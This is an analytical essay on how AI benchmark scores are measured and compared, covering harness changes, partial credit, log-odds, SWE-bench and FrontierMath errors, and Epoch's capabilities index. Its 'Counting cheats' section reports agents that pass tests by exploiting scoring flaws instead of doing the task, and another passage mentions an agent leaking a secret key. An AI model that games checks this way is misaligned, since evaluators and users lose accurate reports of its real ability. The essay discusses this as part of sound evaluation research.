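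The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9%, from a new harness, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, from the standard one. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is still an eightfold increase, but these reports also credited the model with the new harness's effect.

Even the comparison between 0.5% and 62.7% isn't perfectly controlled. In June, ARC Prize rewrote the models' instructions to state explicitly that their notes would carry over to the next turn. It did not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000. The old wording mainly affected GPT and Gemini models, which had been replying with an action but no notes. It probably made less difference to Opus 4.6.

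### Counting cheats

An agent can pass a test without doing the task, for example by exploiting a mistake in the scoring program. The evaluator then has to count the attempt as a failure or a success, or leave it out.

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 50 are honest successes, 20 are cheats and 30 are failures. Its success rate is 50% if cheats count as failures, 50/80 = 62.5% if the evaluator leaves them out, and 70% if they count as successes. Counting cheats as failures always gives the lowest of the three rates, and counting them as successes always gives the highest.

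METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, faced this choice with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It estimated the model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, at 11.3 hours when it counted runs with cheating as failures and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Another way of treating those runs gave 71 hours. The highest estimate is at least about 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four and a half doublings. The gap is much wider than in the example because a time horizon is measured in hours, and a moderate change in success rates can shift it by a large multiple.

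Each way of scoring cheating biases the result. Counting cheats as failures measures how often the agent did what the evaluator wanted, but an agent that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting them as successes gives credit for finding flaws in the test, which may have little to do with the work the test was meant to represent. Leaving them out can make the agent look better, because agents may cheat more often when the honest solution is hard, and those hard tasks would then be missing from the average.

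Counting cheats as successes or failures can affect the slope of a progress curve as well as its height. If one model solves half its tasks honestly and never cheats, and its successor also solves half honestly but cheats on another fifth, they score the same when cheats count as failures. When cheats count as successes, the successor scores 20 points higher.

All three methods depend on the evaluator noticing the cheats, because an unnoticed cheat counts as an ordinary success. *OSWorld 2.0* describes a search for loopholes before release, using manual review, automated tests and trial runs by several leading agents. In one example, a task asks for the shortest walking route, and a scorer that checks only the stops on the way would accept a driving route.

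### Weaknesses of partial credit

Giving partial credit requires deciding how much each part of a task is worth. The Last Ones counts every step equally. ARC-AGI-3 weights each level by its number, and human reviewers checked that the weights in OSWorld 2.0 were balanced. These are reasonable choices, but they don't follow from facts about the tasks.

Suppose a test grades a report on ten equally weighted checkpoints, eight for formatting and two for correct figures. An agent that gets all the formatting right and both figures wrong scores 80%, while an agent that does the opposite scores 20%. If each figure checkpoint instead counts five times as much as a formatting one, the scores become 44% and 56%, and the second agent leads.

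Easy early steps cause a different problem by giving a weak agent credit before it reaches anything difficult. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while holding a wrong theory of what a click did. The mistake did not matter until the second level, where the model never recovered from it. Random play wins the simple first level of another game, ls20, about once in 355 tries. ARC Prize gives early levels low weights, which limits the credit for such wins but also hides some real progress by weak models.

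Some work has no value until it is finished. An expenses claim with every receipt attached pays nothing if the agent never submits it. A half-finished claim might still save time if a person could easily take over, which depends on how clear the agent's work is and how long it takes to check.

Unfinished work can also leave things worse than before, and a count of completed checkpoints doesn't subtract the damage. *OSWorld 2.0* describes an agent that uploaded a software project but exposed a secret access key in one of its files. The benchmark checks for such side effects separately, and only on some tasks.

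## Percentages near the floor and the ceiling, and log-odds

The April 2026 change to the ARC-AGI-3 rules could double the leading score because that score was below 1%. Percentages are hard to interpret near both 0% and 100%. Near 0%, a test may be too small to register real improvement. Near 100%, gains have to shrink, and errors in the questions can make them shrink much earlier. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), stretch both ends of the scale, which solves some of these problems but creates a few new ones.

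### Improvement too small for the test

If a model tries each of n questions once, its score can change only in steps of 1/n. Suppose four successive models have the following true success rates on a test of 100 questions.

| True success rate | Log-odds | Chance of scoring 0 out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | −9.2 | 99% |
| 0.1% | −6.9 | 90% |
| 1% | −4.6 | 37% |
| 10% | −2.2 | 0.003% |

The success rate grows tenfold from each model to the next, which is almost a straight line in log-odds. But the first two models will most likely score 0, the third 0 or 1, and the fourth about 10. Someone who saw only those scores would think the ability had appeared suddenly in the fourth model.

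A score of zero also rules out less than it seems to. If the success rate is p, the chance of failing every question is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After zero successes on 100 questions, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3%, which is 300 times the first model's true rate. On 500 questions the bound is 0.6%. The bound still holds when questions differ in difficulty, because those differences make a score of zero less likely at the same average success rate.

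Guessing makes scores near the floor of a multiple-choice test noisier. On 100 four-option questions, a model that only guesses gets 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of 4.3. If it learns 1% of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score rises by only 0.75 percentage points. The test would need about 13,000 questions for that rise to be twice the standard deviation.

### More questions or more attempts

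Schaeffer and colleagues defined a test's resolution as 1/n, where n is the number of questions, and improved it by generating more arithmetic problems for the GPT-3 models. Arithmetic problems take almost no effort to generate, but nobody can mass-produce research-level mathematics problems this way.

An evaluator who can't add questions can let the model try each one many times. OpenAI used this approach to forecast how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short Python functions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the fitted curve as

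−(average of log pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

Here the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem, C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants. Averaging the logarithms gives small improvements on hard problems much more weight. Suppose a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, and its successor raises the second rate to 1%. The average pass rate rises by less than half a percentage point, from 45.05% to 45.5%. The average log pass rate rises by 1.15, as much as if both pass rates had more than tripled.

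OpenAI registered its forecast before training finished, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the method needs problems that every model solves at least once in many attempts, and it couldn't forecast an ability that the small models lacked. According to Berti and colleagues, OpenAI never disclosed the full method.

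*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an open alternative called PassUntil. The evaluator samples answers to a question until r of them are right, where r is usually one or two, and estimates the success rate as r/K, where K is the number of attempts. Sampling stops at 100,000 attempts if the model hasn't succeeded. Easy questions use few attempts, which leaves most of the computing budget for the hard ones.

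The researchers trained two series of models and used those with up to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the success rate of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. They tried fitting one curve to the whole test and fitting a separate curve to each question.

| Test (model series) | Actual success rate | Error of one curve for the whole test | Error of separate curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (1) | 5.99% | +9% | −0.05% |
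| HumanEval (2) | 4.28% | +21% | +3% |
| Date Understanding (2) | 0.35% | +9% | +2% |
| Emoji Movie (2) | 0.26% | −9% | +19% |

The errors are relative to the actual rate. Separate curves did better in three of the four cases, though for the hardest questions they also relied on the loss on the correct answer. The 0.05% error in the first row is the paper's headline result, but it is the best of the four results, and the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next one. The last two rows are better evidence about resolution. Emoji Movie is a well-known example of an emergent ability, and a model with a success rate of 0.26% would probably score zero on an ordinary test of 100 questions.

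PassUntil's estimates can be too high, however. If sampling stops at the first success (r = 1) and the true success rate is 1%, the estimate r/K averages 4.7%, because a lucky early success raises it sharply. An evaluator can remove this bias by waiting for at least two successes and using (r − 1)/(K − 1). The bias matters less for the forecasts than for the success rates themselves, since it affects both the points used to fit a forecast and the result used to check it.

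Finer resolution didn't make every ability follow the expected curve. If success follows the exact-match formula, and loss falls as a power of model size, then log(−log p) plotted against the logarithm of size is a straight line. Hu and colleagues found that the line bent towards faster improvement on five of eight tasks that tested learning from unusual examples. They also proved that a chain of reasoning steps, each following the formula, would bend it the other way, because the hardest step eventually limits the whole chain. They suggest that a model may have several circuits that can solve the same task, with the fastest-improving one taking over, but they describe their test of this idea as superficial. On the other three tasks, the smallest models sometimes failed all 100,000 attempts.

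A success rate of 0.01% requires about 10,000 attempts for each success, which is practical for short Python functions but not for agent tasks that run for hours. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) continues the work on tests where models write their own answers. Van Adrichem and colleagues (2026) used another approach, giving models hints that raise the success rate so that fewer attempts are needed.

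### Gains that have to shrink

A model that scores 90% can't gain more than 10 percentage points. If each new model makes half as many errors as the last, the scores might run 80%, 90%, 95% and 97.5%, with gains of 10, 5 and 2.5 points. In log-odds the gains are nearly equal, at 0.81, 0.75 and 0.72. Near the top of the scale, halving the errors always adds about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to the log-odds. Taking the logarithm of the pass rate wouldn't even out these gains, because it stretches the scale only near zero.

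Many benchmarks have a ceiling below 100% because some of their answers or tests are wrong. A simple correction puts the score on a scale from the guessing floor to the real ceiling:

corrected score = (p − floor)/(ceiling − floor)

Scores can be corrected by rescaling them to the range between the floor and the ceiling. With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 95%, a score of 60% becomes 50% because it is halfway between them. This correction can reverse a conclusion about the trend. For example, if three successive models score 80%, 85% and 88% on a test with no guessing and a true ceiling of 90%, the uncorrected scores show slowing progress in log-odds, with gains of 0.35 and then 0.26. The corrected scores show accelerating progress, with gains of 0.75 and then 0.95.

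| Score | Log-odds | Gain | Corrected score | Corrected log-odds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.39 | – | 88.9% | 2.08 | – |
| 85% | 1.73 | 0.35 | 94.4% | 2.83 | 0.75 |
| 88% | 1.99 | 0.26 | 97.8% | 3.78 | 0.95 |

Progress slows down on the uncorrected scale and speeds up on the corrected one, but this result depends heavily on the ceiling. When the floor is zero, the corrected odds are p/(ceiling − p), so a small error in the ceiling changes them a lot when the score is close to the ceiling. In this example, the two corrected gains are equal at a ceiling of 91.9%, and any higher ceiling gives a slowdown.

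Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies the same correction to WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit a working program. The guessing rates and ceilings come from the benchmark, and Epoch sets negative corrected scores to zero. A steady trend fitted the resulting index best, although only about a year of the data predates reasoning models.

A benchmark's published error rate can't always be used to set its ceiling. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports invalid-question rates of up to 42%, with the highest for GSM8K, but the axis of its chart is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be invalid. An error rate of 42% across the whole benchmark would also limit scores to about 58%, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-4's 92% on GSM8K in 2023, even though OpenAI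 had included some of GSM8K's training questions in the model's training data.

### The ceiling of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems taken from real software projects. A model gets a description of a bug or missing feature and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* mentions an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the problems contained errors.

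In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, so they rejected working solutions. Others checked for extra features that the model had no reason to add.

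The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems and comes to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If all 82 were impossible and every other problem was sound, the ceiling would be 83.6%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning included the name of a required parameter, recalled from the software's release notes. If those 31 are among the 82, memorization raised that model's ceiling to at least 89.8%.

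Stanford HAI's AI Index expresses each year's best score on SWE-bench Verified as a percentage of a human baseline, so its reported rise from about 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025 does not contradict these ceilings. The raw scores in the same chapter run from about 63.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the best raw score of 2025 was about 80%, "close to 100%" implies a human baseline of roughly 80%. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) repeated the figures without mentioning the baseline, which makes the benchmark look almost solved.

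METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured a different kind of ceiling. METR asked four maintainers of three of the projects whether they would accept code changes written by AI models, mixed with 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. Before this correction, acceptance by maintainers rose 15.5 percentage points a year more slowly than the automated score. The correction made the maintainers' trend 47% steeper, which reduced the difference to 9.6 points. METR considers even this difference weak evidence, and among models that were the best at their release it fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

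METR also had maintainers look at some changes that had failed the automated tests. They found that the tests had rejected valid changes on only 1 of 27 problems, far below the rate of flaws in OpenAI's audit. The two figures measure different things, because OpenAI deliberately chose problems that a strong model kept failing, and a weaker model's solution can be wrong even when the test is flawed. With 27 problems, METR's result is also compatible with a true rate of up to 19%.

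### Testing a claimed slowdown

In the same article, dated 23 February 2026, OpenAI wrote that progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The AI Index, published later that year, cited the benchmark as an example of "rapidly accelerating" progress. The two claims cover different periods, since the AI Index compares the best score from each year.

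Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.8% in March 2025, about five months before the 74.9% score, so we can use its score as a rough starting point for testing OpenAI's claim. The table shows the average gain per month on four scales.

| Scale | March to August 2025 | August 2025 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Log-odds, ceiling of 100% | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Log-odds, ceiling of 89.8% | 0.14 | 0.10 |
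| Log-odds, ceiling of 83.6% | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Progress slowed when measured in percentages, and switching to log-odds removes little of the slowdown. If the log-odds are calculated with a ceiling of 83.6%, the slowdown disappears. It remains if the ceiling is above about 84%, so the result depends on whether models could solve more than a handful of the flawed problems. If another model was already ahead of Gemini in March, the earlier gains were smaller and the slowdown was weaker on every scale.

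OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the dataset. In its contamination tests, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some problems or their original solutions, so part of the later gain may have come from memorization. Progress on the benchmark appears to have slowed, but the scores don't establish whether the models' coding ability was improving more slowly.

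### Repairing a benchmark

Correcting a benchmark's faulty questions is better than adjusting its scores, because it doesn't require guessing where the ceiling is. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The update released on 12 June addressed errors in 42% of all problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed 5, leaving 295. In Tier 4, the hardest set, it corrected 12 and removed 7, leaving 43.

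If all of those errors had caused right answers to be marked wrong, the old ceilings would have been 57% for Tiers 1–3 and 62% for Tier 4. The true ceilings were probably higher, since some errors may not have had that effect. Even so, a model's score on the old version could have stopped rising while the model still had much more mathematics to learn.

Scores rose after the correction while the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Epoch's announcement, reposted in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. A model that scores higher on the new version than on the old one hasn't become better at mathematics, although Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) said the new version "shows a significant increase in AI math capabilities". A chart that used the old version for earlier models and the new one for later models would therefore show a false jump. Epoch retested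 a selection of earlier models on the new version, which makes a consistent series possible.

### Where log-odds mislead

Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so a perfect score cannot be plotted. One common fix is to add half a success and half a failure to the results. On the 43 problems of FrontierMath Tier 4, this puts a perfect score at 4.5, but adding a tenth instead of a half would put it at 6.1. The rule of 3/n also applies to perfect scores. Getting all 43 right shows with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 7%, which means log-odds above 2.6.

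Just short of a perfect score, one or two questions can dominate the trend.

| Problems solved out of 43 | Log-odds | Gain from one more problem |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | −0.05 | 0.09 |
| 40 | 2.59 | 0.43 |
| 41 | 3.02 | 0.72 |
| 42 | 3.74 | Infinite |

In log-odds, the 42nd problem solved counts nearly eight times as much as the 22nd. Going from 40 to 42 solved problems adds as much as solving 12 more in the middle of the range. One faulty answer key or lucky guess could therefore look like a year's progress. Epoch normally scores only the 41 problems it keeps private, which makes each one count slightly more.

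Log-odds can also create an acceleration when questions differ in difficulty. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and each new model raises the log-odds of success on every question by 1.5.

| Model | Log-odds, easy half | Log-odds, hard half | Percent correct | Log-odds of the total | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | −3.0 | 50.0% | 0 | – |
| 2 | 4.5 | −1.5 | 58.6% | 0.35 | 0.35 |
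| 3 | 6.0 | 0 | 74.9% | 1.09 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 90.9% | 2.30 | 1.20 |

Progress is steady on every question, but the gain in the log-odds of the total more than triples. The first improvement barely raises the total because the easy questions are already near the ceiling and the hard ones are still near the floor. The log-odds gains are uneven because the evaluator averages the percentages before taking log-odds, which gives a different result from averaging the questions' own log-odds. Hu and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each question because they faced a similar problem near the floor. Logistic ability models avoid the problem by estimating how hard each question is.

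## Ability indices fitted to many benchmarks

An ability model estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each AI model together, so it can put models that never took the same test on one chart. Psychologists developed this approach, called item response theory, for human exams. The best-known version for AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes its method. When Epoch AI launched the index, it said the index could reveal changes in the pace of progress, which is possible only if the index is an interval scale.

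### From a score to a distance

The index assumes that the score of model m on benchmark b follows

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's discrimination, which is how steeply scores rise with ability. The link function σ is the logistic curve here, so a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Discrimination is high when a benchmark's questions are about equally hard, because a small gain in ability then lets a model answer many more of them.

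Solving the equation for ability gives

C_m − D_b = (log-odds of the score)/α_b

Lewis gives an example of two models that score 27% and 88% on the same benchmark. Their log-odds are −1 and 2, so the models are 3 units apart in ability if the benchmark's discrimination is 1, and 1.5 units apart if it is 2.

The scores are observed, but the 3-unit distance between the two models depends on the link function. If we replace the logistic curve with a straight line that has the same slope at 50% and stops at 0% and 100%, the two models are 2.4 units apart. The choice matters more near the ends of the scale. A third model that scores 99% is 2.6 units above the model that scores 88% on the logistic curve, but only 0.4 units above it on the straight line.

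### Joining benchmarks through shared models

Suppose an old benchmark and a new one both have a discrimination of 1. Model X takes only the old one and scores 50%, so its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model Y takes both, scoring 88% on the old one and 27% on the new one. Y is therefore 2 units above the old benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 3 units harder. Model Z takes only the new one and scores 88%, which puts it 2 units above that benchmark's difficulty and 5 units above X, although X and Z have no benchmark in common.

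Real data have more gaps. The table shows Epoch AI's listed scores for three mathematics benchmarks, with each model's ECI in that edition. OTIS Mock AIME is a set of practice problems for an American school competition.

| AI model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 116.8 | 70% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 139.2 | – | 58% | 3% |
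| GPT-5 | 149.6 | – | 91% | 27% |

None of the listed models has a score on both GSM8K and FrontierMath, so OTIS Mock AIME has to connect them. Only five models have scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, and they scored 82–92% on the first and 1–7% on the second. These scores are toward the ends of the scale, where the choice of link function makes the most difference. The full index includes other benchmarks that help connect GSM8K to FrontierMath, so it is less fragile than an index built from these three alone.

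Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They then fitted the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best reproduced the scores, with a small penalty on large values to prevent extreme estimates.

The scores cannot determine the zero point or the unit of the ability scale. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the differences between them, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. Halving every ability and difficulty while doubling every discrimination also gives the same predictions. Ho and colleagues fixed both the zero point and the unit by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. On this scale, GPT-5 has an ability of 2.65 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 1.81.

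The published ECI instead fixes GPT-5 at 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, which makes one of the old units worth about 24 points. GPT-5's score is 46% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the old scale and 15% higher on the published one. Neither percentage is meaningful, because each depends on where the scale sets zero, but comparisons between gaps are the same on both scales.

A single number describes the results fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fit accounted for 81% of the variation on average. The errors differed by model family. Claude models tended to beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified and fall short on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

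### The acceleration of 2024

Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend to the models that were the best when released. The bend came in April 2024, when the pace rose by a factor of 1.95, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This was just short of the doubling they required to declare an acceleration.

Ho and colleagues also tested the detector on simulated data. It usually found a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, and in up to 54% under some conditions. If the pace doubled in one period out of ten and the detector caught every doubling, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be real. They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

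Epoch AI later extended the series back to December 2021. It reported a 90% acceleration in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, but urged caution about estimates from before 2023.

In Epoch's table of scores, the best score rose by 18 points between Google's GLaM in December 2021 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, or about 8 points a year. More than half of that rise came in the first three months, between GLaM and GPT-3.5. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 Turbo, the best score rose by about 4 points a year on average. From GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it rose by about 17 points a year. The size of the acceleration therefore depends heavily on the uncertain early scores, but progress still accelerates without them.

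The date of the bend is also uncertain. Epoch links the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, did not come out until September 2024. If scores rose suddenly, fitting a line that can bend but not jump may place the bend too early. There may also be a dating error. The table lists Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 in May 2024, but the benchmark data behind the mathematics table above give almost exactly that score to the September version and 126.4 to the May version.

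In a later analysis, Epoch AI dates the start of the new trend to September. It finds that frontier scores have risen by a steady 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

### Eight curves and four metrics

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested the acceleration by asking which kinds of curve would have predicted later scores. It used four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an ability index built from mathematics questions, and a similar index built from WeirdML V2. It fitted eight curves to each:

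- a single straight line
- separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models
- a line that could bend once
- five curves that could steepen over time, from one that accelerates only logarithmically to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date

Epoch used expanding-window validation to judge the curves by their forecasts rather than their fit to past scores. It fitted each curve to the results up to a certain date, measured how far its predictions missed the later results, then added one more observation and repeated. For the ECI, the first window ended in June 2024. The main criterion was the error over the six months after each window. Epoch also checked whether removing a single observation, or a block of them, would change which curve did best.

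On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. Several of the steepening curves did nearly as well, so the study doesn't establish a precise growth rate or show that the acceleration is continuing. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best.

The result also held when Epoch changed how it selected the models. One version included only mainline releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Another filled in daily values between record-setting models, so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress.

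Epoch attributes the lack of acceleration on WeirdML V2 to developers not having focused their recent reinforcement learning on its restrictive format, which allows no outside tools. The three metrics that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can easily use the problems for training. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. Epoch also warns that "reasoning" covers several changes that arrived within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer.

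Expanding windows protect against overfitting, but accurate forecasts of ECI points don't show that the points are equal steps in ability.

### How much depends on the link function

Lewis argues that the intervals in the ECI come from the link function, much as the intervals in IQ come from the bell curve. IQ tests rank people and then spread the ranks out to match a normal distribution, so the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 by definition.

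Ho and colleagues found that a clipped straight line like the one above did about as well as the logistic curve in cross-validation. The clipped line explained 86.8% of the variation and the logistic curve 86.4%, but the logistic curve scored slightly better on two standard criteria for comparing statistical models.

Changing the link function for every benchmark may not affect the trend much. With the logistic curve, model Y is 2 units above X, and Z is 3 units above Y. With the straight line, those gaps are 1.5 and 2.4. The total distance shrinks by about a fifth, but the ratio of the second gap to the first only rises from 1.5 to 1.6. If the three models came out a year apart, both scales would show about the same acceleration.

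Lewis accepts this and calls the choice of link function relatively minor. He finds a correlation of about 0.97 between the models' ECI scores and their ranks, so even a chart of ranks looks similar. (Ranks would still be a poor measure of pace, because a company could create an apparent burst of progress by splitting one upgrade into 100 small releases.)

Lewis's more serious objection is to the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. Suppose the new benchmark's scores rise faster above 50% than the logistic curve does. Z's 88% might then put it only 1 unit above the benchmark instead of 2. Z would be 2 units above Y, the same distance as Y is above X, so there would be no acceleration. Lewis sees no reason why chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should all relate to general ability in the same way. He adds that some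 benchmarks look more S-shaped than others in Epoch's online plots of scores against the ECI, but that the data are too noisy and sparse to determine the exact shapes.

If each benchmark can have its own curve, any monotone transform of the abilities can fit the same scores. But this doesn't show that real benchmarks differ enough, and in the right direction, to produce a near-doubling in pace. Someone would have to measure how large the differences need to be.

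### Benchmarks that changed along with the models

Lewis describes one way the 2024 acceleration could be an artifact. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. He calculates that their discrimination averages about 1.5 times that of earlier benchmarks, or about twice as high without the penalty on large values.

Higher discrimination doesn't distort ability estimates if the fit estimates it correctly. Suppose a benchmark's true discrimination is 2 and scores on it rise from 27% to 88%, a gain in ability of 1.5 units. If the penalty lowers the estimated discrimination to 1.5, the estimated gain is 2 units, a third too large. Errors like this would make progress seem to speed up as soon as models reached the newer tests.

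The change in the benchmarks' subject matter could have a similar effect even if discrimination is estimated correctly. Suppose models gain 1 unit of knowledge and 2 of reasoning every year. If the old benchmarks test knowledge and the new ones test reasoning, the index rises by 1 unit a year at first and 2 units a year later, although neither skill has accelerated. Lewis suggests that something like this happened when evaluators began giving reasoning tests to reasoning models.

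He finds some support in the other metrics. WeirdML V2, which showed no acceleration, is a single benchmark with fairly low discrimination, so its axis had less opportunity to shift. In the mathematics index, the only pre-2024 benchmark has 30–40% lower discrimination than the others.

Lewis calls this analysis ad hoc and far from conclusive. Benchmarks may have become more discriminating, and the fit may have correctly accounted for that. Older tests may also seem less discriminating only because most models in the data now score near the top of them, or because fewer models took them.

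Epoch AI found that non-reasoning models gained only 6 points a year, which is another reason to doubt that the upper part of the scale is simply stretched. Stretching should also have sped up the non-reasoning models that reached that part. The slow trend does not count against a shift towards reasoning, because such a shift would favour reasoning models in particular.

Ho and colleagues refitted the index 100 times on random selections of benchmarks. The median pace was 0.54 units a year (95% range 0.43 to 0.64), almost the same as the 0.55 from the full set, so a few unusual benchmarks are not driving the overall rise. But random selections usually keep the same mixture of old and new tests, so refitting on them doesn't test Lewis's explanation.

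A reader of Lewis's essay proposed more direct tests: refit the ECI with other link functions, score each model only on benchmarks older than the model, or let discrimination differ between benchmarks from before and after a model's release. Lewis replied that he expected the acceleration to survive other link functions and to weaken only mildly on older benchmarks. Such results wouldn't fully convince him that the acceleration is real, but if it disappeared, he would count that as much stronger evidence against it. His prediction makes an artifact seem less likely than his essay alone might suggest.

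Another reader argued that the ECI is validated by its agreement with METR's time horizons, much as correlations between different mental tests support the idea of general intelligence. Ho and colleagues found that ability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Lewis agreed that this supports a general sense in which some models are more capable than others. But he thought it was weaker evidence about the acceleration, because both measures may have shifted towards reasoning at about the same time.

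According to Lewis, Epoch says in its published answers to common questions that the ECI is linear in capability, or at least in how impressive models are, though it may not be linear in other things people care about. Jean-Stanislas Denain, who helped develop the method, commented on a draft of Lewis's essay, but Lewis notes that this doesn't imply agreement. Ho and colleagues had already acknowledged that the estimated abilities depend on the choice of benchmarks and that no single number can fully describe a model.

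### The gap between GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5

When Ho and colleagues included data from before 2023, their index gave a version of GPT-3 an ability of 1.01, GPT-4 1.62 and GPT-5 2.61. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was therefore 0.99 units, compared with 0.61 for the step before it. They describe the second step as possibly twice as large, although by their estimates it was 1.6 times as large. The result surprised them, and many people had found GPT-5 the less impressive advance.

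Ho and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 felt like a smaller step because people had seen many intermediate models since GPT-4. Lewis thinks this impression needs no special explanation, because equal distances on the index won't necessarily feel equally impressive. Ho and colleagues also warn that the estimates for early models rest on little data.

The lack of data seems to matter in Epoch AI's later published scores. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, has 104.6 points, GPT-4 has 125.8 and GPT-5 has 150. The two steps are nearly equal, at 21 and 24 points, but InstructGPT's confidence interval runs from 80 to 112, so the first step could easily have been larger than the second. The comparison is therefore too uncertain to be much evidence of whether the scale matches people's impressions.

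### Rasch models, Mokken scaling and school tests

Fixing the discrimination at the same value for every question gives a Rasch model, in which a unit of ability has a definite meaning. If that value is 1, an AI model with one more unit of ability than another has about 2.7 times the odds of answering any given question correctly. Elo ratings in chess have the same property, since a player rated 400 points above another has ten times the odds of beating any given opponent.

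When discrimination varies, as it does in the ECI, one more unit of ability multiplies the odds by 2.7 on a benchmark with a discrimination of 1 and by 7.4 on a benchmark with a discrimination of 2. The order of difficulty can also change with ability. The table compares a question with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 0.5 to one with a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 2.

| Ability of the AI model | First question | Second question |
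|---|---|---|
| −2 | 27% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 73% | 95% |

The second question is harder for the weak model and easier for the strong one.

A Rasch model avoids this problem only if the questions have equal discrimination. To meet that condition, an evaluator would have to discard many existing benchmarks or design new ones. Lewis's main objection is that the resulting intervals would still describe the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, not capability itself.

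Mokken scaling makes much weaker assumptions. It requires that the chance of success never fall as ability rises, but it doesn't specify the shape of the curve. It can therefore include benchmarks whose curves differ, though it recovers only the order of the models. A Mokken scale could show that GPT-5 is more able than GPT-4, but not that progress went from 8 to 15 points a year, because the size of the gap between two models has no meaning on the scale.

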